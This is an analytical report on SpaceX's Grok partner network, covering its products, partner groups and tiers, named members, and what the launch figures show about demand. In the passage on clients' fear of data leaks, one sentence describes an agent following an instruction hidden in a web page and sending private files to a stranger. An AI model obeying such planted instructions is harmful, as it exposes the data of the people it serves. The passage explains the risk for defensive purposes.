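# The SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network for Grok

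## SpaceX's AI business and how partner programs work

The SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network is a program for outside companies that install Grok, SpaceX's family of AI models and products, for business customers or connect their own software to it. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs, opened the program on 22 October 2026. The company reported more than 130 firms in the early-access phase (SpaceXSI, *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network*, 2026). Many software vendors run similar programs, but SpaceX was new to business AI, and it bought both parts of the business behind the network, Grok and the coding tool Cursor, within the same year.

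### From xAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence

Grok began at xAI, an AI start-up that Musk founded. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and acquired the social network X in the same deal. Mogensen's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* gave the combined company's reported value as $1.25 trillion. In a memo at the time, Musk justified the deal by arguing that AI needs enormous amounts of electricity, which data centers in orbit could draw from the sun. xAI had already started courting employers by introducing two workplace versions of Grok on 30 December, only weeks before the merger, as TechInformed noted in its coverage of the deal.

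To reach programmers, SpaceX signed an agreement in April with Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, a code editor in which AI models write and revise software. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026), SpaceX could either buy the company for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. Anysphere dropped talks with investors that would have valued it at more than $50 billion. The companies were a fairly obvious fit because Cursor was popular but relied partly on other companies' models, and SpaceX had the computing power to train new ones. SpaceX says it has the equivalent of a million H100s, Nvidia's leading data-center chip until 2024.

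SpaceX renamed the AI division SpaceXAI, probably in May. SiliconANGLE still called it the "xAI unit" in late April, and the new name was in use by 8 July, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the release of Grok 4.5, though a later SiliconANGLE story, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), dates the change to July. In June, SpaceX listed its shares on Nasdaq in what was then the largest initial public offering on record.

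SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August, according to 新浪网's *SpaceX整合AI编程版图* (2026). SpaceX paid the $60 billion price entirely in stock, Kovar (2026) reported in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*. Cursor told its users that SpaceX's chips would allow more capable models at lower cost.

The latest name came from a term promoted by President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would replace "artificial" with "super" in its documents, so that AI would become "super intelligence". On 4 October an X user asked Musk about turning SpaceXAI into SpaceXSI, and Musk replied "Yes, we will make that change", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026). Lange (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*, counted three names since February, not including this one. By 12 October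 the company was signing its announcements SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence.

xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are names for the same business, which was called xAI until about May 2026, SpaceXAI until early October, and SpaceXSI since. In SpaceX's financial accounts, the "Super Intelligence segment" includes not only Grok and Cursor but also X and compute leasing, which means renting data-center capacity to companies such as Anthropic and Google.

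### What a business can buy

The most basic product is the model itself. A customer's program sends text to Grok through an application programming interface (API), and SpaceX charges by the token, a fragment of a word. SiliconANGLE reported an August price for Grok 4.6 of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. A faster edition costs twice as much.

Grok Business and Grok Enterprise are chat products for employees. TechInformed described shared conversations, answers that cite source documents, and a connection to Google Drive that preserves each file's existing permissions. The Enterprise version is for larger organisations and adds features their IT departments often require, such as custom single sign-on (one company login for every tool) and automatic syncing with the staff directory. xAI also promised not to train its models on customers' data.

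SpaceX has also sold smaller tools, including a Voice Agent Builder, released in July, that lets a small business set up an AI to answer customer service calls. Martin Peers of The Information thought SpaceX was "late to the party" with this and its coding model, since rivals already sold both kinds of product. But he took the releases as a sign that the company wanted a regular AI business in addition to renting out its data centers.

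Programmers originally had two products, Cursor and Grok Build, a coding tool that runs in the terminal, the text-only window where developers type commands. SpaceX has since merged them. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that Cursor had taken the name Grok Build. The partner network opened more than a month before that, so most writing about it uses the name Cursor.

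Customers of the merged product can still choose other companies' models. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) lists models from Anthropic and Google among the options, along with several open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. OpenAI had planned to end Cursor's access on 12 November but extended it, with no new end date. Cursor reportedly brought SpaceX roughly 50,000 business customers, but Cursor's own notice of the sale gives no customer count, so the figure is best treated as an order of magnitude. Those businesses chose a code editor, and some may use Grok in it all day while others never do, so the customer count alone is not enough to estimate demand for Grok.

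Since 12 October SpaceX has also sold most of this as a bundle. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) describes paid plans at $8, $30, $100 and $200 a month that combine Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the premium version of X. Teams pay the same $30, $100 or $200 per person and also get administrative controls. Enterprise customers can manage Grok and Cursor from one dashboard and use both from a single usage pool.

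### Grok Bot

Grok Bot, which SpaceX launched on 11 August 2026, is an AI agent, a program that carries out the steps of a job by itself. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* says it appears to be the first product to come out of the combination of xAI and Cursor.

A user installs the app on a computer or an iPhone, creates a Bot and describes the job in an ordinary message. The Bot works on its own cloud computer, which has a web browser and a terminal, so the job continues after the user closes their laptop. It signs in to the user's apps and websites and works in them directly. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), this includes sites that offer no clean API, which is useful in offices that run on old web portals. The Bot stops and asks the user when a decision needs a person.

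How often a Bot stops for the user's approval depends on the job. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) describes a sales Bot that researches potential customers and drafts emails but leaves the user to send each one. It also describes a customer support Bot that pays out routine refunds on its own, within the business's refund policy. A user can also have a Bot follow along as they do a task so that it can later do the task alone, or put several Bots in a group chat where they pass work to one another.

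SpaceX soon extended the product from individuals to teams. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), dated 28 September, introduced Bots that a group of colleagues can share. The team gives its Bot files and instructions, plugins for applications such as Salesforce, and credentials for services without one. The Bot remembers what it learns about its role, but each person's conversations with it stay private. Version 1.0 followed on 2 November. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) describes Bots that join Microsoft Teams and video calls and offer to take on work before anyone asks.

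Nearly all of this is the seller's own description. Constellation Research pointed out that the glowing early reviews on X came from people SpaceX had given advance access, and that the company didn't appear to have disclosed which models the Bots ran on. On security, it noted that SpaceX encrypts the cloud computer and lets customers opt out of having their data used for training, but isolates only by user, so all of one person's Bots share a machine.

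At launch, access cost at least $120 a month. Constellation Research named three plans that included it: SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Each had a weekly allowance, and SpaceX charged by the token for any use beyond it. Ten days later, the company extended access to SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the standard Cursor Teams plan. Large companies could only join a waitlist.

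The price of entry has since dropped, but it's hard to say by how much. SpaceX's launch post now also lists the ordinary SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans. These two plans and X Premium+ used to cost $90 a month together, so either one alone must have cost well under $120. The $30 tier of The X Subscription carries "the benefits of" all three, which suggests that $30 now buys a Bot, but SpaceX's table of plans doesn't specify which tiers include one. In *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, Parvez (2026) was still warning readers in November about a "jumble" of subscription plans.

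SpaceX evidently edits its posts after publishing them, so a post's date is a weak guide to when the company wrote the text. The launch post is dated 11 August, yet its list of plans is longer than the one SpaceX published on 21 August. The Team Bots post, dated 28 September, uses the name SpaceXSI six days before Musk agreed to adopt it.

### How software vendors use partners

A software company can sell through its own staff or through other firms, known in the trade as "the channel". A partner program is the company's formal terms for working with those firms. The kinds of partner differ mostly in what they do for the customer and where their money comes from.

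Suppose an insurance company wants Grok to read incoming claims and send each one to the right department. It might first hire a consultant to work out which parts of the job to give to Grok and how the claims department should change. The insurer's fee goes entirely to the consultant, and the vendor earns money only if the insurer then buys a subscription.

A systems integrator then connects Grok to the insurer's claims database, document archive and login system, which all came from different companies. The insurer pays the integrator by the hour or by the project and pays for Grok separately. On a large job the integrator's bill can easily exceed the price of the software, which is why these firms will train staff on a product they earn nothing from selling.

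A reseller, by contrast, earns its money from selling software. It might buy a $100 licence from the vendor for $80 and keep the difference, or pass the order along and collect a commission. The insurer gets one invoice for software from many vendors, and somebody to call when something breaks.

The last kind of partner is another software maker, known as an independent software vendor (ISV). If the insurer manages its claims in another company's program, that company can build a plugin that lets Grok read and update the records. The insurer keeps paying its usual subscription. Often the two software makers don't pay each other, because each hopes the connection will make its own product harder for customers to give up. Some vendors, however, run a plugin marketplace and take a cut of the sales.

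In practice, firms combine these roles. Scott Blahauvietz of Ahead, a Chicago technology services company in the network, described to Kovar a package in which SpaceXSI's coding assistant runs on Amazon's cloud and Ahead provides consulting, and perhaps also runs the whole system afterwards under contract.

SpaceX sorts its partners into two groups. Transformation Partners are consultants, integrators and services firms. They work through forward-deployed engineers, who build and run the system from inside the customer's organisation. Marketplace Partners build plugins and integrations. Kovar's account of the program mentions no resellers or commissions, and SpaceX didn't respond to a request for details. Blahauvietz called the arrangement "a services partnership at this point", which would mean that partners earn money from the customer's project and SpaceX earns money from Grok.

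Vendors usually rank their partners in tiers and certify the partners' staff, partly to protect themselves. If an integrator botches a project, the customer will probably blame Grok, so the vendor wants some proof of skill before it endorses the firm. Certificates and tiers also help customers choose a partner, since they can't easily judge which of a hundred firms knows a product that came out last summer. Tiers encourage partners to invest as well. A firm that trains more engineers or brings in more customers moves up, and in return the vendor typically offers sales leads, technical help or better terms. Blahauvietz said SpaceX's tiers depend on capability, engineers and some customer metrics.

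Partner programs can help a company with few enterprise salespeople sell faster. A large corporation can take many months to approve new software because of security reviews, legal negotiations and a pilot project, and the vendor has to assign people to each deal. A consulting firm that has worked for the same corporation for ten years already has contacts there. SpaceX hasn't published the size of its AI sales force, but it appears to have started small. The dedicated sales and engineering teams it described in its May share-offering documents were for Starlink, its satellite internet service, in aviation, shipping and land transport.

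Much of the rest seems to have come with Cursor. The "contact sales" link in SpaceX's launch post for Grok Bot leads to a Cursor sales page. Ashley Hickey, who previously ran Cursor's North American partner sales, appears to be the executive in charge of the partner network. Ahead is in the network because it was a Cursor partner before the purchase. Blahauvietz didn't think SpaceX had "a very mature partner program" of its own and credited Cursor with much of the new one.

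A vendor selling through partners gives up some control over how its product performs in the customer's hands, and its partners have little loyalty, since most of them also carry its rivals' products. Kelly Yeh, the president of Phalanx Technology Group, a Virginia firm that works mainly with Microsoft products, hadn't yet engaged with SpaceX when Kovar called but planned to. Yeh intended to follow all of these technologies until it became clear which would win. A firm in that position risks little by joining one more program, and it can join before any client has asked for Grok.

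## What SpaceX announced on 22 October 2026

SpaceX announced the network on a short web page with a link for companies to apply. The page describes the program in fewer than 200 words, followed by endorsements from partners, so any interpretation of the program depends a lot on how SpaceX worded a few sentences.

SpaceXSI presents the network as its official program for companies that build products and services with Grok for "our joint prospects and customers". Prospects are potential customers, so SpaceX evidently wants partners to help it win new customers as well as serve existing ones.

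### What the two groups do

Transformation Partners help customers deploy Grok across a whole organisation. SpaceX gives little more detail, but Cursor had partners with the same title before the network opened, and one of them, the software consultancy Exadel, described the work more fully in an undated notice, *Scaling Cursor Beyond the Early Adopters*. Exadel explains that a single programmer can pick up Cursor over a weekend, but problems begin when two hundred have to use it. Somebody must decide how to review code that an agent wrote, which models staff may use, what to tell an auditor, and what to do about engineers who don't want to take part. Exadel's engineers join the client's teams and write software with them while they settle these questions.

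SpaceX had already opened a marketplace inside Grok Build in June for the plugins that Marketplace Partners build. xAI's *Grok Build Plugin Marketplace* (2026) describes a plugin as a single installable package that can combine components such as "skills" (written instructions for a particular job), "hooks" (scripts that run automatically at set moments) and an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for giving an AI model access to outside data and tools.

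Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, offers a typical plugin. A developer finds it in Grok Build's marketplace, installs it and signs in to their Railway account. Its skill gives Grok instructions for setting up and launching software on Railway, and its MCP server gives Grok access to the developer's projects. Its hooks support commands that include safety checks. The marketplace installs the plugin from one fixed version of Railway's code, so later changes don't reach customers until somebody updates the marketplace entry.

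The marketplace opened with plugins for programmers, such as MongoDB's for databases and Sentry's for tracking down errors. An office that wants Grok Bot to work in its accounting or sales software needs different plugins. SpaceX doesn't explain in the announcement how the marketplace and the network relate. A company with a plugin in the marketplace might automatically count as a Marketplace Partner, or it might have to apply.

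### Tiers and accreditation

Kovar reported that each group has three tiers. A Transformation Partner's tier depends on its experience and its customers' success, which roughly matches Blahauvietz's description. Kovar gave no criteria for Marketplace Partners. The obvious measure for a plugin maker would be how many customers install the plugin and keep using it, but that's a guess.

Customers can't learn much from a partner's tier without knowing the thresholds. Anthropic, by comparison, publishes the requirements for its lowest services tier: at least ten certified people, two customers with Claude in production within the past year, and one public customer story. SpaceX's "experience and customer success" could be as strict, or could be left to the judgement of whoever manages the partner's account.

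SpaceX also runs an accreditation program for forward-deployed engineers. These engineers work for the Transformation Partner, whereas at many AI companies they work for the vendor. SpaceX gets more engineers without hiring them, and the partner gets a credential to show its clients.

SpaceX seems to have taken the scheme over from Cursor. When Exadel announced that it was a Cursor Transformation Partner, its engineers were still "working through" Cursor's AI Forward Deployed Engineer accreditation. So at that time a firm could apparently join and use the title before its engineers had finished the accreditation.

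The Cursor connection also affects what the training shows about an engineer's skills. Engineers trained under the older scheme learned to deploy a code editor that runs other companies' models as well as Grok, and Exadel gave that choice of models as one of its two reasons for picking Cursor. SpaceX may since have added Grok Bot and the chat products to the course, but the announcement contains no syllabus, course length, exam or price.

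SpaceX promises partners "training, tools, and support" for work with shared customers, again without details. The tools could be free test accounts or sales slides, and the support could come from a named SpaceX engineer or through the same queue that other customers use.

### An illustrative project

A made-up example shows where each kind of partner would come in. The companies, events and fees in it are fictional.

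A distributor of plumbing parts to builders gets several hundred emails a day about late deliveries. For each one, somebody in customer service looks up the order in a sales program, checks a fifteen-year-old warehouse system and writes back. The distributor also has 40 programmers, a few of whom already use Grok Build and like it. The head of IT asks a consulting firm whether Grok could take over the emails.

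The consulting firm is a Transformation Partner. It starts with one team and one workflow, as Exadel does with its clients, and agrees in advance to measure results by the average time to answer an email, which is now six hours. Two accredited engineers work in the customer service office for twelve weeks.

The maker of the sales program is a Marketplace Partner, so Grok Bot can read the orders once an administrator has installed the maker's plugin and granted permission. The warehouse system has no plugin because its maker went out of business years ago. The system's web page logs everyone out after ten minutes, so the engineers use Grok Build to write a connector instead of having the Bot sign in there as an employee would.

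Next the engineers set limits on what the Bot may do on its own. It may answer questions about delivery dates, but a person must approve any offer of compensation above $50. In the fifth week the Bot starts promising dates for parts that are out of stock. The engineers can't tell whether the fault lies in their connector, the plugin or Grok itself, so they need help from SpaceX and the plugin's maker at the same time. A good partner program would help here, because a consulting firm outside it might wait days for an answer. After fixing the fault, the engineers teach the distributor's own programmers to maintain the system, and then leave.

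At $200 an hour, two engineers working 40 hours a week for twelve weeks cost the distributor $192,000. If 25 employees get team plans at $100 a month each, SpaceX receives $30,000 a year, plus any charges for extra usage. The maker of the sales program earns only its usual subscription. SpaceX therefore makes much money from the project only if the distributor keeps using Grok for years or extends it to other departments.

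### What the numbers count

SpaceX could include both of those partners in its published figures whether or not the project worked.

SpaceX said that more than 130 companies "participated" in the early-access phase, which could mean anything from running Grok at ten clients to signing up and watching a training video. 凤凰网's *SpaceX联手英伟达等130多家公司，部署并改进Grok AI系统* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report of the launch, says only that the companies received early access, and they may not have used it. Six days after the launch, Kovar wrote that SpaceX "currently has" these partners in early access, as if the phase were still going on. SpaceX used the past tense but gave no dates, so it isn't clear how long the phase lasted or how many of the companies stayed.

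The 130 is the total number of companies in both groups. SpaceX could have reached it without any paying customers for Grok, since the announcement gives no revenue and no number of contracts, deployments or customers.

Some of the companies came to the network through Cursor, as Ahead did. Before the network opened, Adams had announced six large partners for Cursor in *Introducing Cursor Benchmark Partners* and promised news of a wider "Cursor Partner Network" later in the year. Three of the six were Databricks, NVIDIA and Snowflake. According to EconoTimes' *zeb Says It Joined SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), SpaceX's launch page profiles four partners: these three and the consulting firm Bain.

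SpaceX's network may well be the program Cursor was planning anyway, with Grok added. If so, the count of 130 companies partly reflects how many firms wanted to work with a popular code editor, and doesn't show that each of them chose Grok.

SpaceX's other figure, "engineers trained at more than 30 organizations", is a count of employers and doesn't show how many engineers were trained. One engineer at each would make about 30 people, while 50 at each would make 1,500. SpaceX mentions the accreditation program in the same sentence but doesn't say how many engineers earned the accreditation, and an engineer can attend a course without passing it.

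SpaceX doesn't say how many of the 130 partners are plugin makers, which don't need forward-deployed engineers, so the share of Transformation Partners with trained engineers is unknown. The 30 organisations with trained engineers make up about a quarter of all partners. If half the partners were plugin makers, those 30 would be nearly half of the Transformation Partners, which would be a respectable start for a new program. SpaceX also doesn't say whether all 30 took part in early access.

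The remaining claims have no numbers. SpaceX reports "growing adoption" of Marketplace Partners' products alongside Grok, which could describe even a very small increase. It also writes that partners are helping customers "from startups to Fortune 20 companies" (the twenty largest American companies by revenue). Firms like Bain and NVIDIA were helping such customers before Grok existed, so the claim does not establish that any of the twenty uses Grok, though a reader would naturally infer it and it may be true.

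The company probably has more useful figures. Cursor's *Partnerships Lead, GSIs & SIs*, a job advertisement from before the acquisition, lists three measures of success for the person managing its relations with large systems integrators: the potential sales that partners influenced, how much faster deals closed, and the growth of deployments at large customers. Any of these would reveal more about the network than a count of participants does, but the announcement's description of the program includes none of them.

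The figures SpaceX did publish are probably accurate, because it has been a listed company since June and a false number could get it into trouble with investors and regulators. The same risk gives it a reason to use vague phrases like "growing adoption", which are hard to prove wrong. The announcement is good evidence about things SpaceX decides for itself, such as the two groups and the existence of an accreditation. To find out whether businesses buy more Grok because of the network, one would have to ask the customers or see how many sales SpaceX credits to partners.

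### Terms missing from the announcement

In its description of the program, SpaceX doesn't say whether partners must pay to join or to train their engineers, whether they earn a commission or a share of revenue from customers they bring in, or whether they can resell Grok. Kovar and EconoTimes don't report these terms either. Blahauvietz's account suggests that partners can't resell Grok yet.

It is equally unclear what partners must do for SpaceX in return. Cursor's six earlier partners committed to investing in forward-deployed engineers and research, and to sharing what they learned with executives at client companies. SpaceX lists no such commitments for the network, gives no thresholds for the tiers, and doesn't say whether partners may also deploy rival models. A ban would be surprising, since Ahead openly plans to combine SpaceX's coding assistant with other vendors' technology.

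There also seems to be no complete list of members. EconoTimes noted that SpaceX doesn't describe the partners on its launch page as the full list, and that the page omits zeb, which calls itself a Launch Partner. So a customer can't use the announcement to confirm a consultant's claim that their firm belongs to the network. The firm's tier matters more than its membership, and the customer would need to ask SpaceX about both.

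Vendors often keep commercial terms in their application materials or partner contracts, so SpaceX may well have settled all of this, even though it didn't answer Kovar's request for details. The missing details matter more to outsiders, who can't tell how much the partners have committed to Grok. SpaceX's total of 130 could include both firms that paid a fee and put fifty engineers through a course and firms that only filled in a form.

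SpaceX doesn't appear to have changed the groups, tiers or terms since October, but it has released Grok Bot 1.0 and merged Cursor into Grok Build. It hasn't made clear whether engineers who trained before those changes need to retrain.

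## Who the partners are and what they say

Press coverage and company statements identify about a dozen of the more than 130 members. SpaceX profiled four of them on its launch page. Bloomberg's story on the launch, which 凤凰网 relayed, named three more, and Kovar listed four technology services firms. Another member, zeb, announced its own membership.

| Member | What it does | Who names it as a member | Likely group |
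|---|---|---|---|
| Bain & Company | Management consulting | SpaceX, on its launch page | Transformation |
| Databricks | Data storage and analysis | SpaceX, on its launch page | Marketplace |
| Snowflake | Data storage and analysis | SpaceX, on its launch page | Marketplace |
| Nvidia | AI chips and software | SpaceX, on its launch page | Unclear |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Consulting, mostly for the US government | SpaceX, according to 凤凰网 | Transformation |
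| Apollo Global Management | Investment management | Press reports of the launch | Unclear |
| Galatiq | Supplies forward-deployed engineers | Press reports of the launch | Transformation |
| Ahead | Technology services | Kovar, and Ahead's own executive | Transformation |
| EPAM Systems | Software engineering | Kovar | Transformation |
| NTT Data | IT services | Kovar | Transformation |
| Tech Mahindra | IT services | Kovar | Transformation |
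| zeb | AI deployment | zeb | Transformation |

The last column is an inference from Kovar's definitions of the two groups. Apollo fits neither because it is an investment manager, not a business that installs software or writes plugins.

### What each member brings

Bain's endorsement, the first on the launch page, is about programming. SpaceXSI quotes the firm on a shift "from AI-assisted to AI-led software development", which Bain says is a matter for business leaders as well as engineers. Bain describes a "step change in productivity" as an opportunity, so this is a forecast. Cursor was built for this kind of work, and a client could follow Bain's advice without using Grok's chat product or setting up a Grok Bot.

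Snowflake and Databricks sell cloud systems in which companies store and analyse their data. If a finance manager asks Grok which customers are late in paying, Grok needs the invoices, which many large companies keep in one of these two systems. A good integration would let Grok query the invoices where they are, under the company's existing access rules, so nobody would have to copy the data. Providing that integration is a Marketplace Partner's job, but both companies had also promised Cursor that they would invest in forward-deployed engineers, which is closer to what a Transformation Partner does.

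Booz Allen Hamilton earns most of its money from American federal agencies. SpaceXSI's website lists both a business product and a government one, and a consultant that already works inside those agencies is an obvious way to sell the government product. Galatiq sends engineers to work on site at companies that want to use Grok, according to 凤凰网.

EPAM, NTT Data and Tech Mahindra employ several hundred thousand people between them, so a partnership with one of them might involve a whole division or one team of thirty. Kovar gives no details of the agreements with EPAM and NTT Data, but links to a *CRN Asia* report on a partnership between Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT company, and SpaceXSI to bring AI coding into "enterprise modernisation". Modernisation usually means replacing or rewriting old software, such as a bank's payment system in a language that few programmers still know well. A coding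 agent can read the old program, describe what each part does, translate it piece by piece and write tests to check that the new version behaves like the old one. A client may have millions of lines of such code, so a single contract could use many tokens.

Tech Mahindra's agreement and Bain's endorsement are both about writing software. Neither Kovar nor the two Chinese outlets that covered the launch, 凤凰网 and 新浪网, name a customer or report a measured result from Grok for any of these members.

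### The zeb case

zeb (2026) announced on launch day that it had joined as an "official launch partner". As SpaceX's launch page didn't mention zeb, a sceptical reader might wonder whether the claim is true.

zeb is probably a partner too. SpaceX headed its four profiles "some of our key Launch Partners", so there must be others. zeb's press release used the program's full name and went out at 1 p.m. New York time on the day the network opened. A firm that had only read about the network that morning would have had to work very fast. It would also be foolish for a small company to invent a partnership with a company as closely watched as SpaceX, which could easily deny it.

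The release is less useful as evidence that anybody is buying Grok. According to EconoTimes, zeb said that Substrate, a product it describes as an autonomous deployment engine, would help customers introduce SpaceXSI's technology, integrate it with their operations and then use it more widely. EconoTimes found no customers, contract terms or quantified results in the release. The release was partly an advertisement to zeb's existing clients, who had hired it for other work. zeb told them they could call their account teams that same day to discuss deployment.

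zeb also calls itself "frontier-agnostic", meaning that it will work with the models of any leading AI developer. In the same announcement, then, it promoted Grok and assured clients that it had no special attachment to Grok. That's a sensible position for a deployment firm, and probably an honest one.

### Nvidia's and Apollo's other business with SpaceX

The press featured two members, Nvidia and Apollo, in its headlines and opening sentences. 新浪网 noted that both had worked with SpaceX and Musk for some time. Nvidia supplies the chips in SpaceX's data centers. Apollo had helped finance the AI business and was reportedly one of the first Wall Street firms to test Grok internally.

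The test is the only one of these ties in which someone at a partner used the product. Its outcome would be useful to know, because a firm that tests software may drop it or go on to buy many licences. 新浪网 does not report a purchase.

On 26 October, four days after the network opened, SpaceX agreed to a $40 billion deal with Apollo to finance AI chips, according to Reuters' *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026). The two companies signed the final version on 1 December, for up to $51.3 billion. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo*, called it the largest AI-chip financing on record and took the terms from SpaceX's 4 December filing.

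Under the deal, an entity managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy equipment containing Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, and lease it to SpaceX in batches for about five years each. For a $1 billion batch, SpaceX pays 15%, or $150 million, before the entity buys anything. The entity finances the other $850 million, which SpaceX pays back in 19 quarterly instalments of about $45 million. Faisal gives the rate as 8.28%. If that works like ordinary annual interest on the unpaid balance, it would add about $18 million in the first quarter and less each quarter after that.

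The money comes largely from outside investors. On 20 November, Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs set the price of about $44 billion of notes, which are loans that investors can trade. EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026) reported that strong demand had led the two firms to enlarge the sale. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) presents the final lease as larger than the note sale, which is true but a little misleading, because SpaceX's up-front payments cover about $7.7 billion of the total if Apollo's entity buys all the equipment. The remaining $43.6 billion is almost exactly what the notes raised.

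Nvidia sells the chips, and Apollo earns its return from SpaceX's rent. Both can make money this way even if no business buys Grok. SpaceX can rent the same kind of capacity to other AI companies, and already does. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, or about $6.3 billion in total. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Nvidia was on both sides of the deal, because it has invested in Reflection and supplies SpaceX.

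Outsiders know less about the hardware than about the loan. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000* (2026) cites analysts who say SpaceX wanted 30,000 racks and may get 20,000. Each of these racks holds 72 processors, so 20,000 would hold about 1.4 million. SpaceX's filing doesn't give a chip count or name any sites. Nvidia won't start delivering until the first half of 2027, so companies that deploy Grok this winter will run it on the chips SpaceX has now.

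The lease has also changed Apollo's position in the industry. The Information's *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips* presents the firm as a big new player in AI computing, ahead of the "neoclouds", younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Apollo now has an unusually large financial stake in SpaceX's ability to pay rent until the early 2030s. An investor with that stake would want to be publicly associated with SpaceX's new sales program whatever it thought of Grok.

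### What two integrators told CRN

Kovar interviewed people at two firms for *CRN*, a trade magazine for companies that install and resell technology. They spoke more candidly than they could have on a launch page.

Ahead ranks 24th on *CRN*'s 2026 list of American solution providers. Scott Blahauvietz, its vice president of AI sales, said he was "super excited" about the program, but he also told Kovar that nearly every large company is evaluating several AI vendors. Some have committed to one or two, he said, while others keep changing their plans because they expect each new model to outperform the last.

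Ahead therefore plans to add SpaceXSI's coding assistant to a program it already sells for using AI throughout software development, from planning to release. It normally pairs that program with a hyperscaler, a giant cloud company such as Amazon. Blahauvietz expected SpaceX to integrate Cursor and Grok more tightly, "and then finding those enterprise use cases". The tighter integration came within about a month, when Cursor was renamed Grok Build. His mention of use cases suggests that in late October even a willing partner was still working out what large companies would use Grok for, though he may only have meant that every customer needs its own plan.

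These admissions deserve more weight than the excitement. Blahauvietz gains nothing by telling a trade magazine that SpaceX's partner program was immature or that customers are hedging, so he most likely believes both.

Kelly Yeh of Phalanx hadn't joined the program and had no need to flatter SpaceX. Yeh had two reasons for looking at it, and neither had much to do with Grok's quality. The first was Musk, "arguably the most successful businessperson on the planet", who in Yeh's view wins more often than he loses. The second was that the market has room for a firm that knows Grok. Yeh will steer many clients toward Microsoft's Copilot, but some don't want to deal with Microsoft, Anthropic or Google. Yeh considers ChatGPT "already saturated", presumably meaning that too many firms already sell services around it.

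Phalanx has already connected AI to the data lakes of a couple of clients. A data lake is a store where a company pools data from all its systems, often in raw form. Yeh wanted to try Grok on a data lake, but first asked how the back end would keep a client's proprietary data from leaking. Yeh called this "the number one thing I hear from every client".

Clients can mean several things by a leak. The AI vendor might train its models on their data, and some of it might later appear in an answer to another customer. A junior employee might learn what the directors earn from an AI that can read the whole data lake because somebody connected it with an administrator's account. Or an agent that reads private files and outside web pages might follow an instruction hidden in a page and send the files to a stranger. Each kind of leak needs a different remedy, and a contract is enough only for the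 first.

SpaceX's safeguards, such as its promise not to train on business customers' data, don't cover how an integrator should connect Grok to a particular client's data lake. A partner program could offer tested designs and an engineer to call, which would be more useful to a firm like Phalanx than a partner badge for its website.

Two interviews are a tiny sample, and Kovar found both firms through the trade. People who install technology for a living tend to see business opportunities in new technology, but neither firm mentioned a client who had asked for Grok.

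### From famous names to demand

The presence of Nvidia, Bain and Snowflake on the launch page doesn't show that large companies want Grok. Firms of this kind seem to join such programs even when their clients aren't asking for the product, and they don't seem to have to give up anything to join.

Joining costs little compared with what it might bring in. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a consulting firm spends $10,000 of staff time on an application and a training course, and that one Grok project would earn it a $50,000 profit. Joining then makes sense if the firm thinks it has more than a one-in-five chance of winning a project. Its managers could be right to sign up even if they think it quite unlikely that any client will want Grok. The same calculation applies to similar programs from other vendors, which is why many of these firms have joined those too.

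The calculation also leaves out some reasons to join several programs early. The client usually chooses the AI vendor, and an integrator that can't work with that vendor loses the job to one that can. If Blahauvietz is right that models keep overtaking each other, a firm trained on only one model will regularly be selling one that has fallen behind. Membership in several programs also makes a consultant's advice look more neutral.

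Praising the network commits a partner to even less than joining it. Bain sells advice on reorganising software development, so a paragraph calling this a "strategic imperative" advertises Bain as much as SpaceX. Bain would have nearly as good a reason to write that paragraph if no client had ever mentioned Grok as it would if clients were clamouring for it, so the paragraph gives outsiders little evidence of demand. SpaceX also chose whom to quote, and vendors don't use their launch pages to quote partners whose pilot projects failed.

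At least four of the twelve partners in the table (Nvidia, Databricks, Snowflake and Ahead) already had a partnership with Cursor when they joined the network. Apollo, like Nvidia, gains from SpaceX's spending on chips, and zeb describes itself as neutral between AI vendors. The other six (Bain, Booz Allen, Galatiq, EPAM, NTT Data and Tech Mahindra) earn fees by installing or advising on whatever their clients buy.

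There may still be demand for Grok. Large consulting firms have limited attention and probably wouldn't give it to a product they thought nobody would ever want. Training is better evidence of demand than a logo, because an engineer who spends a week learning Grok can't bill a client for that week. A partner that pays full price to use Grok in its own offices would be stronger evidence, as would a client that agrees to be named and is still using the product a year later. Apollo's test of Grok comes closest to the first, but Apollo also does many billions of dollars of business with the seller.

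### How the ties could still win customers

According to 新浪网, SpaceX has tried to catch up with its AI rivals partly by winning customers through companies in Musk's business circle. Such ties can help create demand even when they are poor evidence of current demand.

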